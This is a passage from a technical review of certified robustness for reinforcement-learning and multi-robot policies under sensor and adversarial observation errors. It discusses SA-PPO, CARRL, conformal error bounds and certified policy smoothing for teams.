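A weak attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. On Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo robot, SA-PPO scored about 3,670 under the attack that was then standard, no lower than its normal score of about 3,520. Zhang and colleagues then developed a stronger attack, which trains a new Q-network for the finished policy and uses it to find the observations that lead to the worst actions. Under this attack, SA-PPO's score fell to about 1,400. It still did better than ordinary PPO, which fell to about 780, but the earlier test had missed most of this weakness. In the same study, ordinary adversarial training on half of the steps produced a policy that scored 174 even without an attack.

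Zhang and colleagues also devised an attack that searches for the largest change in the action, whether or not the change does harm. It lowered SA-PPO's score on Hopper only to about 3,000. Yang and colleagues used this weaker attack to compare CAROL with competing methods, so their finding that CAROL performs about as well as those methods when attacked should be tested with a stronger attack.

In later work, the attacker is also a policy, trained by reinforcement learning to lower the victim's return over a whole episode. Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often produce a weak one against another, so a policy can look robust because nobody tuned the attacker for it. They trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Their training method, Advis, estimates the return under attack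 from ordinary episodes. It weights each episode by the product, over its steps, of the action's worst-case probability divided by its original probability. In their MuJoCo tests, policies trained with Advis were more robust than those trained with earlier methods, but the estimate is used only for training and doesn't provide a certified guarantee.

Training against attacks raises the further question of how strong they should be. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground a policy can recover from almost any false observation, but on the bridge the same error makes the task impossible, and the policy learns nothing from it. They therefore adjust the strength to the situation. An attack is allowed in a given state only if the best response to it still achieves a value of at least

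Q_worst + α ( Q_normal − Q_worst ),

where Q_normal is the best value without an attack, Q_worst is the best value under the strongest attack, and α is between 0 and 1. If these values are 1 and −0.25 and α is 0.6, the policy must still be able to earn 0.5. Since nobody can compute these values exactly, a trained network estimates the return for 40 different strengths, and the method looks for the largest one that meets the condition.

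Schott and colleagues trained HalfCheetah policies against attacks of different strengths, with three training runs per setting. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength and worse at others. Training at random strengths gave more even results. Training with adaptive attacks at α = 0.6 gave higher returns than either method, both with and without an attack.

The method gives no certificate, and its main idea only partly suits robots. During training, it weakens attacks in situations where mistakes are hardest to recover from, such as a doorway with another robot coming through, but a real sensor is no more accurate in those situations. A policy trained this way would still need to be tested or certified there at the full sensor error.

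## How large an observation error should the guarantee cover?

To certify a policy at the full sensor error, an engineer first has to decide how large that error can be. The proof does not cover some real errors if the perturbation set is too small, but a set that is too large makes the bounds so loose that every action looks bad. Everett and colleagues say that a precise description of the uncertainty is the key factor in how well robust methods perform.

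### One limit for all inputs, or one for each

A single ε suits pixels, but it is arbitrary for a robot's observations, which mix units. Setting ε to 0.1 would allow an error of 10 cm in a neighbour's position, 0.1 metres per second in its velocity and 0.1 radians in an angle. If that angle is the direction to a neighbour 10 metres away, the error shifts the neighbour's apparent position by about a metre. If positions were measured in centimetres instead, the same ε would allow a position error of only a millimetre.

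A policy can also be more sensitive to errors in some inputs than in others. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) took a PPO policy for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant offset to one input at a time. The policy scored 3,548 without an offset. With an offset of 0.4, it scored 3,584 when the offset was added to the torso's angle, 1,094 when it was added to the torso's height, and 415 when it was added to the torso's angular velocity.

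The choice of norm determines how errors in different inputs combine. For example, a robot that observes the positions of ten neighbours receives twenty coordinates, and the error limit might be 10 cm.

| Norm | Quantity limited to 10 cm | Error per coordinate if all twenty are equally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm | Each coordinate's error | 10 cm |
| 2-norm | Length of the whole error vector | 2.2 cm |
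| 1-norm | Sum of the absolute errors | 0.5 cm |

If the 1-norm or 2-norm of the observation error is bounded, a large error in measuring one neighbour reduces the error allowed for the others. This may be a reasonable model of an attacker with limited power, but it is a poor model of sensor noise, because a sensor that measures one neighbour badly does not measure the rest more accurately as a result.

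Randomised smoothing normally certifies a round ball under the 2-norm. Adding a different amount of noise to each input stretches the ball, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves for classifiers. If input i gets noise σᵢ and the winning answer has probability p, the answer is stable for every error δ with

√( (δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.9 and noise of 0.1 metres on position and 0.3 metres per second on velocity, the guarantee covers a position error of 0.128 metres or a velocity error of 0.38 metres per second, but not both at once. The result is equivalent to rescaling the inputs so that each has the same amount of noise, so it should carry over to smoothed policies.

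### The two-standard-deviation rule

Gaussian errors are unbounded, so no finite ε covers every case. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations of the sensor's error, which datasheets routinely give, to account for the worst case with 95% confidence. This is right for one coordinate, since a Gaussian error stays within two standard deviations with probability 0.954. But the true state lies in the set only if every coordinate is within its limit. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.954², or 91%, for one neighbour's two coordinates. For ten neighbours it is 0.954²⁰, or about 39%, so at any instant the robot is probably outside its guarantee.

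| Errors that must all stay within the limit | Coverage at 2σ | Limit needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 95.4% | 2.0σ |
| One neighbour | 91% | 2.2σ |
| Ten neighbours | 39% | 3.0σ |
| Ten neighbours, 100 steps | almost 0 | 4.2σ |
| Ten neighbours, one hour at 10 steps per second | almost 0 | 5.4σ |

A round ball needs a radius of 5.6σ to cover ten neighbours at one instant.

The required limit grows slowly with time because large errors are so rare under a Gaussian distribution. Under that distribution, an error beyond 5.4σ should occur about once in 15 million readings, but a datasheet's standard deviation doesn't show how often such rare errors actually occur. A single standard deviation also doesn't fit all situations. *PEM* (2023), a model of perception errors for testing autonomous vehicles, lists distance, occlusion and dark or unreflective surfaces among the factors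 that worsen detection.

Coverage can be higher when the coordinates' errors are correlated, as when an error in the robot's own heading displaces all its neighbours together. If all twenty coordinates shared a single error, coverage at 2σ would stay at 95.4%. Šidák's inequality guarantees that coverage for jointly Gaussian errors is never lower than for independent ones. Without the Gaussian assumption, we can only add up the failure probabilities, which guarantees just 9% coverage.

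When a sensor's errors are correlated over time, the risk is concentrated in fewer robots. Across many robots, 4.6% of readings exceed 2σ whether each sensor makes a fresh error at every step or has a constant calibration error. With fresh errors, a robot's sensor exceeds 2σ at least once in 99% of 100-step runs, usually briefly. With constant errors, most robots' sensors never exceed 2σ, but 4.6% do so at every step until someone recalibrates them.

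Widening the limit to fix the coverage also lowers the bounds on the Q-values. In the earlier example of bound propagation, a limit of 0.1 metres on a neighbour's two coordinates lowered the bound on a Q-value by 0.07. If the Q-value depended equally on ten neighbours, the bound would fall by 0.7, and going from two to three standard deviations would increase this to 1.05. An action with an estimated value of 0.8 would then have a lower bound of −0.25, which is the same as the reward for a collision. Distant neighbours usually affect the Q-value less than this, but the bounds also loosen faster than ε grows. In Everett and colleagues' simulation with ε at 2.0, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

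### Errors that no small ball contains

All of these figures assume that the sensor detects every neighbour and only misplaces it. *KinematicRL* (2026) notes that when robots move through crowds, the number of people they detect changes with occlusion and sensor range. A missed neighbour shortens the list that GA3C-CADRL takes as input, which no change to the coordinates can do. Misses also tend to persist from one frame to the next. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) represents them with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of missing a vehicle depends on whether the system missed it in the previous frame.

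The opposite error is a phantom obstacle, which can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, while a miss can keep it from braking when it should (*MTBF Model for AVs*, 2022). Attackers can cause both errors. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to add more than 16,000 false points to the output of a commercial lidar, and also to remove real points and switch sensors off. Protection against one attack may not help against the other. In *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar-based detectors, the models that best resisted added points tended to be the weakest against removed ones.

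A certificate could cover phantom neighbours by listing the possibilities, as CARRL does with the eight possible images in Pong. If at most one of ten detected neighbours is false, there are eleven possible lists of real neighbours, and the robot can bound the Q-values for each. A missed neighbour is much harder to cover because it could be anywhere the sensor cannot see, moving at any speed.

Swapped identities are another finite case. When two neighbours pass close together, tracking software may attach one's velocity to the other's position. If they are moving in opposite directions at 1 metre per second each, both velocities are wrong by 2 metres per second, even though both positions are exact. Among ten neighbours, there are 45 ways to swap a single pair.

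Delay produces an error that grows with speed. *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) describes walking robots whose communication and control take 100 milliseconds on average. With a safety distance of 10 cm, that limits them to 1 metre per second, and the team capped their speed at 0.8 metres per second to allow for longer delays. A ball of radius speed × delay covers the error, but it also covers many errors that delay cannot cause, since an old reading always places a neighbour where it has already been.

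The per-step ball that covers a constant bias also covers errors that jump from one side to the other at every step, which a badly calibrated sensor would not make. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) adds a limit on how much the error δ can change between steps:

‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

With ε̄ = 0, only a constant bias remains. Attacks restricted in this way still did notable damage to policies trained for robustness. *TCRL* (2026) uses a similar restriction, with an ε̄ that grows over time, to train policies that must respect safety constraints. Both works use the set to generate attacks, but neither provides a certificate for it.

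### Measuring the set instead of assuming it

Conformal prediction derives the limit from recorded errors without assuming they are Gaussian. An engineer records the largest error in each of n runs, sorts these values from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. The error in a new run drawn in the same way will stay within that limit throughout the run with at least 95% probability. Errors within a run can be correlated, because each run contributes only one value.

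The condition "drawn in the same way" is hard for a robot to meet. A larger error limit changes the robot's path, so it sees obstacles from angles missing from the recorded runs. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the worst error over a fixed sample of viewpoints in each room, whichever path the robot takes. Its detector draws boxes around chairs, and the recorded error is how much the boxes must grow to contain every chair from every sampled viewpoint.

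For 85% confidence, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 metres on each side. Averaging over viewpoints instead reduced this to 0.02 metres. In tests with a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of real chairs, the robot was safe in 90% of trials with the larger margin and hit a chair in half of them with the smaller one. The larger margin did not block the robot's way for long, because the software keeps only the space that every view so far has marked as occupied. That step relies on the chairs standing still, so it does not work for moving neighbours. In a team, changing one robot's margin would also alter the paths of all the others.

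*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces the conservatism by giving each region of the state space its own error limit. Geng and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, with a network estimating the car's position from blurred images. They compared it with limits adjusted over time, a better method than splitting the permitted 5% failure probability over the 90 steps, which would require each step's limit to hold with 99.94% probability. To measure conservatism, they computed the range of positions the car could reach at each step and added up the widths. Seven regions gave a total of 4.36, against 5.51 for the best time-based limits, but two regions gave a total above 9. Verification with seven regions took 256 hours instead of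 48, because the calculation has to branch whenever the car could be in more than one region.

### Fitting the set to the policy

Chen, Liu and Katz's method, PD-NUUS (performance-degradation non-uniform uncertainty set), searches for the largest box of observation errors that reduces the policy's discounted return by no more than a chosen amount β. The box has a separate width for each input and changes with the state, so it can shrink when the robot is about to fall.

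Solving this exactly would require knowing how every possible attack changes the states that the policy visits. The method instead uses a local approximation, plus a penalty with weight α on attacks that greatly change the action probabilities. The limit for input i in state s is then

rᵢ(s) = ( κ − |gᵢ(s)| ) / Mᵢ(s).

Here gᵢ measures how quickly a small error in that input changes the expected quality of the action, and Mᵢ bounds how much this effect can grow with the error. The number κ is the same for all states and inputs and rises with β.

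The tests covered three MuJoCo robots, four training methods and four attacks. With ε fixed at 0.1 on HalfCheetah, the worst attack reduced discounted return by 253 points for ordinary PPO and 1.4 for SA-PPO, so the same ε had very different effects on the two policies. With PD-NUUS, the worst measured loss stayed within β in 77% of 48 settings, and within 1.25β in 85%. Some losses were far above β, such as a loss of 128 points for one Hopper policy with β = 40.

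Discounted return also understates the damage done late in an episode. At β = 40, SA-PPO on Hopper lost 31 points of discounted return, but its undiscounted reward under the strongest attack fell from 3,203 to 1,198. Before applying the local approximation, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed β. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and α = 0.15, that limit is over 3 million even if no action is more than one point better or worse than average.

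PD-NUUS tests policies under attack but does not certify them. It also finds the errors a policy can tolerate, whereas a guarantee has to cover the errors a sensor makes. Comparing the two could still be useful, since an input whose sensor error exceeds its tolerated error needs a better sensor or a less sensitive policy.

### When the input is an image

For a policy that acts directly on camera images, a ball around the observation is a set of images. A proof about pixels alone cannot establish that the robots are at least r + r̃ apart, because that is a statement about positions. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) therefore splits the policy into two networks. The first predicts the state from the image, such as the positions of nearby vehicles, and the second chooses an action from the predicted state.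 The first network can learn from correct answers because a simulator provides the true state during training.

The certificate follows the same split. Bound propagation or a form of smoothing gives an upper limit on how far the predicted state can move for any image within ε of the observed one. Bounds on the Q-values over that range of states show which actions an attacker could cause. A tree search like CROP's follows these actions, but it checks the simulator's true state for a collision or a distance below 1 unit instead of adding up rewards. The search raises ε in small steps and returns the last value at which it found no unsafe state.

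Checking the true state makes this a certificate of safety (the fourth claim in the first section's table), but only for a few steps. It also catches mistakes the predictor makes on the simulator's images without any attack, since a robot that misjudges a distance will still collide in the simulation.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik tested horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps in three simulated driving scenarios. The search visited less than 5% of the full tree in every case, and less than 0.01% for 10 steps. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training led to meaningful certificates. Combining RADIAL's loss for the whole policy with a worst-case loss for the state predictor gave high reward and certified safety in all three scenarios.

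Like CROP's search, the method cannot handle random outcomes, and it needs a known starting state. In one scenario, the other vehicles drove at constant speed. The perturbation set is still a ball of pixel changes, with a radius of 1/255 to 3/255 in training, so the guarantee does not cover glare or a hidden vehicle. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates realistic false images that change what the scene contains, and these fall outside such balls.

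Some newer methods derive the set of images from the scene. For simple tasks such as cartpole, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds the value of each pixel as objects in the image move, then combines these bounds with a model of the motion. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of the camera, with extra inputs for everything that varies between images of the same state. Its proof covers every image the learned model can produce, so it applies to a real robot only if the model can produce the real camera's images.

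## Does choosing actions by worst-case value prevent collisions?

In simulation, a robot that picks the action with the highest guaranteed lower bound on value collides less often than one that treats its observations as exact. But if the error limit ε is too large, the robot stops reaching its goal. Most of the evidence comes from two papers on CARRL. Lütjens and colleagues ran the first collision tests in 2019, and Everett and colleagues extended them in the journal version, accepted in January 2021.

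### One robot and one moving obstacle

Both papers used a simulator with two agents. The tested policy steered one of them by choosing among 11 changes of heading, spaced 6 degrees apart. That agent's speed was fixed at 1 metre per second, so it could not brake. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for running out of time.

The Q-network had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 400,000 steps on accurate observations. During training, the other agent stood still, drove straight on, or avoided collisions using ORCA or GA3C-CADRL. In the main tests, it always drove straight to its goal without trying to avoid the robot. The robot misread only the other agent's position.

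Each combination of error size and ε had 100 runs for each of five random seeds, which set the starting positions, goals and radii. All runs used the same trained network, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the network were retrained.

The errors came from random noise, which shifted each coordinate by up to 0.5 metres, and from an attack. The attack works out which way to move the observation to make the ordinary rule prefer the worst action, then shifts each coordinate by the full permitted amount, up to 0.23 metres.

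Without protection, collisions rose steeply as either kind of observation error grew. Increasing ε reduced collisions, especially when the errors were largest. When the observations were accurate, small values of ε lowered CARRL's reward only slightly.

In one illustrated run, the two agents had to swap places. Each had a radius of 0.5 metres, and the noise shifted the observed position by up to 0.4 metres in each coordinate. The ordinary DQN hit the other agent, while CARRL with ε = 0.1 metres got past it. But CARRL's certificate covers a step only if both observed coordinates are within 0.1 metres of their true values. With this noise, that is one step in 16. An attack of 0.23 metres would put every observation outside that range.

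The guarantee therefore cannot explain the benefit in such cases. More likely, CARRL helps because it plans for an obstacle that may be closer than it looks, so the robot keeps a greater distance. That distance also helps against errors larger than ε.

Even when every error stays within ε, the certificate does not rule out a collision. If the network's estimates were exact and all later observations were accurate, a lower bound of q on the Q-value would limit the probability of a collision to 1 − q, because no run earns more than 1 and a run that ends in a collision earns less than 0. With a bound of 0.6, up to 40% of runs could still end in a collision. The limit cannot reach zero while the robot is still away from its goal, because discounting makes a future arrival worth less than 1.

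The collision rates under attack also depend on which attack was used, and this one was designed to fool the ordinary rule. An attacker who knew that the robot compared lower bounds could target that comparison instead and might cause more collisions. Tests with weak attacks have missed serious flaws before, as with SA-PPO on Hopper.

### Why the robot stops reaching its goal

Reward improved as ε rose to about 0.1 metres and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2, although the 2019 paper put the start of the drop at about 0.1. At ε = 2.0, CARRL assumes that the other agent could be anywhere in a square 4 metres wide, and the robot ran away from that agent even though the robot's observations were accurate.

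Reward can fall while collisions are still becoming rarer. If we ignore discounting, the average reward is

(share of runs that arrive) − 0.25 × (share that collide).

Suppose that 80 of 100 runs arrive and 20 collide, for an average reward of 0.75. With a larger ε, 70 arrive, 2 collide and 28 run out of time. The average reward falls to about 0.70, even though collisions fall by 90%. If the collision penalty were 1 instead of 0.25, the larger ε would raise the average from 0.60 to 0.68. The ε that gives the highest reward therefore depends on the penalty the designer chose, and it may not be the safest setting.

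Everett and colleagues offer two explanations for the excessive caution. The first is that Fast-Lin's bounds loosen as the ball grows.

The second is that the network has to estimate the value of states unlike those in its training data. A large ball contains many such states, and cautious driving can take the robot into more of them. Taking the minimum over the ball makes this worse, because one wrongly low estimate can make a good action look bad.

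Better training and exact bounds might not solve the problem. Lütjens and colleagues point out that even with a perfect Q-function, the robot could stop or run away when every action might lead to a collision. They compare this to the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd finds no path it considers safe. The simulated robot cannot stop, so it can only steer away.

The robot could also put off its trip indefinitely, because Q-values are calculated as if observations will be accurate from the next step on. Suppose that the goal is ten steps ahead and the discount factor is 0.97. Driving on could end in a collision for some position in the ball, so the lower bound on its value is −0.25. Turning away adds four steps to the trip, and its value is 0.97¹⁴, or about 0.65, because the calculation assumes that the robot can go to its goal afterwards. The robot therefore turns away,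 but at the next step the ball is just as large, and turning away may have the higher lower bound again.

An engineer has to choose an ε large enough to help but small enough to avoid this behaviour. In the attack tests, the ε with the highest reward rose with the size of the attack. The relationship was weaker for random noise, because most random errors are well below the maximum error allowed, while the attack always used the maximum. Everett and colleagues suggest that a robot could adjust ε while running, but they leave open how to do this without losing the guarantee when the size of the error is unknown.

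The results on other tasks were similar. On cartpole, an attack cut the score from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. On Pong, the reward peaked when CARRL allowed for about as many pixels of shift as the attacker used.

### Do tighter bounds or a larger obstacle work better?

For small errors, the tighter bounds from a linear program almost never changed the action CARRL chose. CARRL did slightly better than the linear program when ε was too small for the attack, and slightly worse when ε was too large. Its looser bounds make it a little more cautious, much as a slightly larger ε would.

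With larger errors, tighter bounds can change the robot's behaviour. Everett, Habibi and How (2020) tested this in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, with a position error of up to 0.5 metres in each coordinate. Their method runs the network on sample points from the ball of possible inputs, then computes bounds for the whole ball. It repeatedly splits the part whose bound lies furthest outside the sampled outputs, because that part loosens the overall bound most. In the illustrated run, the robot reached its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9 and still avoided the other agent. The paper's summary reports a 22% improvement in navigation, which matches the time saved in this single run.

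Splitting works well here because only two inputs are uncertain. In tests on random networks with two uncertain inputs and one hidden layer, up to 100 bound calculations reduced the average error in Fast-Lin's lower bounds from 0.28 to 0.004. With four uncertain inputs, the error fell only from 6.2 to 0.74, although those networks also had more outputs. Halving each input's range once produces 4 parts for one neighbour's two coordinates, but about a million for ten neighbours' twenty.

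A simpler way to allow for position errors is to keep the same policy but increase the obstacle radius it receives as input. If each coordinate can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the true position can be up to 0.71 metres away, along the diagonal. A radius of 0.5 metres would then have to be increased to 1.21 metres to cover every case.

Everett and colleagues compared the values this approach and CARRL gave to going straight and turning hard right in two example states. Enlarging the radius gave lower values than CARRL's bounds for both actions in both states, so they call it more conservative. They argue that CARRL has an advantage because Q-values also reflect how the other agent is likely to behave, such as whether it tends to give way.

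This comparison does not show which method would cause fewer collisions, because it covers only the values. The robot picks the action with the highest value, so lowering all the values by the same amount would not change its behaviour. A fair test would run both methods on the same scenarios and count collisions and arrivals. Enlarging the radius needs no bound calculation, so it is the obvious baseline for CARRL.

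### Using a position margin against a hostile agent

Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL against an agent that tries to collide with the robot. The robot's observations were accurate, so the danger came entirely from the other agent's movements, which depended on a coefficient λ. At λ = 0.5, the agent used ORCA and did half of the avoiding, and at λ = 0 it drove straight to its goal. At negative values, it chose once per second either to aim at the robot's projected future position, with probability |λ|, or to head for its own goal, so at λ = −1 it always tried to collide.

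Collisions became more frequent as the other agent became more hostile, and raising ε reduced them. CARRL allowed for a position error that did not exist, so it kept the robot further from the other agent, which made the robot harder to hit. Some protection gave a higher reward than none against every hostile setting, and larger values of ε tended to work better against more hostile agents. The gain in reward was smaller than in the tests with false observations. When the other agent cooperated, CARRL had very little effect.

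CARRL's certificate does not cover this danger, because it allows only for error in the agent's current position. If an agent moving at 1 metre per second turns round and continues at the same speed, after one second it is 2 metres from where the robot would have expected it to be. A position margin that covered this error would need ε = 2.0, the setting at which the robot ran away from its goal. The smaller margins reduced collisions in these tests, but they do not guarantee safety against a hostile agent.

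### Tests by other groups and on real robots

Wu and colleagues came closest to an independent replication when they included CARRL among the nine methods they compared using CROP. They tested it on cartpole and on a simulated motorway, where the policy can change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. They set ε to 0.1 for cartpole and 0.05 for the motorway, the values that had worked best under noise and attack. They used randomised smoothing to compute the certificates, which therefore apply to a smoothed version of CARRL.

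On cartpole, the methods performed similarly at low noise, and CARRL did better than the others as the noise increased. On the motorway, CARRL did better at low noise, both in keeping its actions unchanged and in certified reward. At high noise, RADIAL, which builds worst-case bounds into training, had higher certified rewards. CARRL's certified rewards at high noise were also well below what it earned under an actual attack, so either the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

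These results support the claim that CARRL makes a policy more robust on small problems, but they do not repeat the collision experiments. Wu and colleagues report certified radii and rewards instead of collision rates. In the motorway task, only one car ran the method, and the reward depends on driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane as well as avoiding crashes.

Wu and colleagues also say that CARRL suits only tasks with few inputs, whereas Everett and colleagues expect it to run in real time on larger ones. The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but the bounds can still become too loose to be useful. CARRL's success on Pong, which has images as input, does not resolve this disagreement, because there it checked a short list of possible images and needed no bounds.

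*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the acronym CARRL for a different, more recent method, "criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning". This method trains a simulated car against an attacker that can interfere only a limited number of times and learns to strike at the most dangerous moments. The car collided in 3.67% of runs under the default settings. The method does not compute worst-case bounds when choosing an action, so this result is not evidence about the CARRL described here.

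No one appears to have published a replication of the two-agent collision experiments, a trial of CARRL on a physical robot, or a test in which more than one robot runs it. Lütjens and colleagues named hardware experiments as future work in 2019. Everett and Lütjens's project web page, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL*, describes only simulated tasks and lists the software as "under release review", but it cites only the 2019 paper and may be out of date. Everett's 2021 tutorial, *Neural Network Verification in Control*, adds no new collision tests and again reports the run in which the robot arrived in 7 seconds instead of 9.

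Computing speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a hardware trial. Even the 2019 program, which handled the 11 actions one after another, took only about 20 milliseconds per decision. A trial would have to deal with errors that the simulations left out, such as missed detections, delays and wrong velocities. The robot would also need a policy that can brake, and its Q-network would have to learn when stopping is safer than turning.

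## How do guarantees for one agent extend to a team?

The certificates so far each cover one robot, and the other robots count as part of its surroundings. In a team, every robot has its own observation error, so a claim about the team holds only when every robot's certificate holds. If each of ten robots has an observation error within its certified radius on 99% of steps, and the errors are independent, all ten errors are within their radii on about 90% of steps.

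The robots also affect one another. When an error changes one robot's action, its neighbours' certificates don't cover the consequences, because the neighbours observe a real change rather than an error.

Sun, Kim and How (2021), in *ROMAX*, allowed for such changes during training. Their Q-network takes in the actions of all the robots as well as their observations. A linear relaxation of the network, similar to the one in Fast-Lin, gives a lower bound on one robot's Q-value when every other robot's action can differ from the expected one by up to ε. Training then maximises

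(1 − κ) · Q + κ · (lower bound on Q),

where κ is a weight between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.2 metres per second, the bound covers a neighbour that drives slightly faster than expected, but not one that turns round. A decentralised robot doesn't know the others' observations and actions while it is moving, so it can't compute this bound to check its own decisions.

In the US research project *Certified Robust Learning for Multi-Agent Planning and Control* (2024–2027), Kantaros calls theoretical guarantees for learned multi-agent policies an open problem, though a few partial results exist.

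### A certified radius for each robot

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) applied randomised smoothing to teams that share one reward. It certified policies trained with two standard methods, VDN and QMIX. VDN estimates the value of a joint action by adding up the agents' Q-values, while QMIX combines them with another network. After training, each agent chooses its action from its own observations.

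The simplest approach treats the team's joint action as a single label, adds noise to every robot's observations, and counts how often the same joint action comes up. This works badly for large teams. Suppose each robot picks its usual action in 95% of noisy samples, which gives a certified radius of 1.64σ for one robot. Four robots all pick their usual actions in only 81% of samples, which reduces the radius to 0.89σ, and ten do in 60%, which reduces it to 0.25σ. With ten robots, the guarantee covers only observation errors whose combined length across the whole team is less than 0.25σ.

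Mu and colleagues therefore count each agent's actions separately. The radius dₙ for agent n comes from CROP's formula, with confidence bounds on the probabilities of its two most frequent actions in place of the rescaled Q-values. The team radius is that of the least robust agent:

D = min { d₁, d₂, …, d_N }.

In the example, every robot keeps its radius of 1.64σ however large the team is. The guarantees hold even if all the robots have errors of that size at the same time, because each robot's action depends only on its own observation. But a single robot near a border between two actions makes the team radius close to zero, and a large team will often have such a robot.

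### Correcting for many statistical tests

Each radius comes from random samples, so it has a small chance α of being wrong. With N agents, the chance that at least one radius is wrong can be as high as Nα, and an episode of T steps needs N × T certificates. Mu and colleagues give two corrections. The stricter one tests each agent at α/N, which keeps the chance of any error at a given step below α.

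They consider this too conservative and also use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong certificates among those issued. For each agent, they test whether its most frequent action has a probability of at least one half. They sort the resulting p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one no larger than its rank times α/N, and accept every agent up to that point. Suppose α is 0.01 and four agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.3. The strict limit is α/N, or 0.0025, for every agent, so only the first passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the first two pass.

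For collision avoidance, the strict correction seems the better choice, because it shrinks the certified radius only slightly. Ten robots acting for 100 steps need 1,000 certificates. If a robot picks the same action in 9,000 of 10,000 noisy samples, the radius for that one certificate is about 1.24σ at α = 0.01. Lowering α to 0.00001, so that all 1,000 certificates hold together with 99% confidence, reduces the radius to about 1.21σ. Allowing 1% of the certificates to be wrong could mean ten wrong ones in that episode.

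Before the Benjamini-Hochberg step, Mu and colleagues multiply each p-value by the agent's importance, which is

Q(s, a) − Σ P(a′ₙ) · Q(s, a with agent n's action replaced by a′ₙ).

An agent's importance is the amount by which its current action beats its average action while the other agents keep theirs. An unimportant agent passes the test more easily, on the grounds that a change in its action would hardly affect the team's reward. But a p-value measures the strength of the evidence about an action, and importance adds no evidence. Importance also depends on the units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten would multiply importance by ten and could change which agents pass.

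The team radius is the smallest radius among the agents that pass the test, so it leaves out any that fail. If three robots have radii of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.045 metres and the fourth fails, the reported team radius is 0.04 metres, even though an error of any size might change the fourth robot's action. That may be acceptable if the fourth robot contributes little to a shared reward, but it can still block a doorway or hit someone. The radius is therefore meaningful only with a list of the robots it covers.

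### A lower bound on the team's reward

Mu and colleagues use a tree search to bound the total reward, as CROP does. At each step, an agent that passes the test keeps its most frequent action, while one that fails may take either of its two most frequent actions. The search simulates every combination, so it accounts for how the other robots respond when one robot's action changes.

The number of paths to search grows quickly with the number of robots. If three robots could each take either of two actions at every step, there are eight joint actions per step and about a billion paths after ten steps. Mu and colleagues stop following a path once its reward reaches the lowest total found so far, but this works only if no later reward is negative. Collision penalties are negative, so certifying a robot team this way would require shifting the rewards or searching every path.

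The published algorithm also appears to have a gap. For an uncertain agent, it computes the radius within which the two most frequent actions together keep more than half of the votes. With three or more actions, that doesn't guarantee that one of the two gets the most votes. If the votes split 26%, 26% and 48%, the agent would take the third action, which the search never tried. Requiring two thirds of the votes would close the gap but reduce the radius by 0.43σ.

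The main tests used two grid games. In Checkers, two agents collect items of different value. In Switch, four agents have to take turns going through a narrow corridor to reach their places. Mu and colleagues drew 10,000 noise samples per decision and set α to 0.01. The table gives the certified radii, in the games' own units, and the guaranteed team rewards.

| Game and training method | Radius, σ = 0.03 | Reward, σ = 0.03 | Radius, σ = 0.1 | Reward, σ = 0.1 |
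|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.012 | 79.84 | 0.031 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, QMIX | 0.014 | 19.96 | 0.038 | 19.96 |
| Switch, VDN | 0.015 | 19.4 | 0.036 | 14.0 |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.017 | −20 | 0.038 | −20 |

In seven of these eight cases, the team earned exactly the guaranteed reward under an actual attack, so no valid bound could have been higher. In the eighth, VDN on Switch at σ = 0.1, the team earned a reward of 14.4 under attack. The result for QMIX on Switch guarantees only that a team that already fails will do no worse.

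VDN earned more reward than QMIX but usually had smaller certified radii. In Checkers, one VDN agent was much more robust than the other, while the two QMIX agents were similarly robust. Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN lets one agent learn a lazy strategy once the other has learned a useful one. The team radius then depends on the less robust agent's policy.

These are the action and reward claims from the first section's table, extended to a team. Neither claim covers the distance between agents, and agents in a grid game have no momentum, so they need no braking distance.

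### False messages between robots

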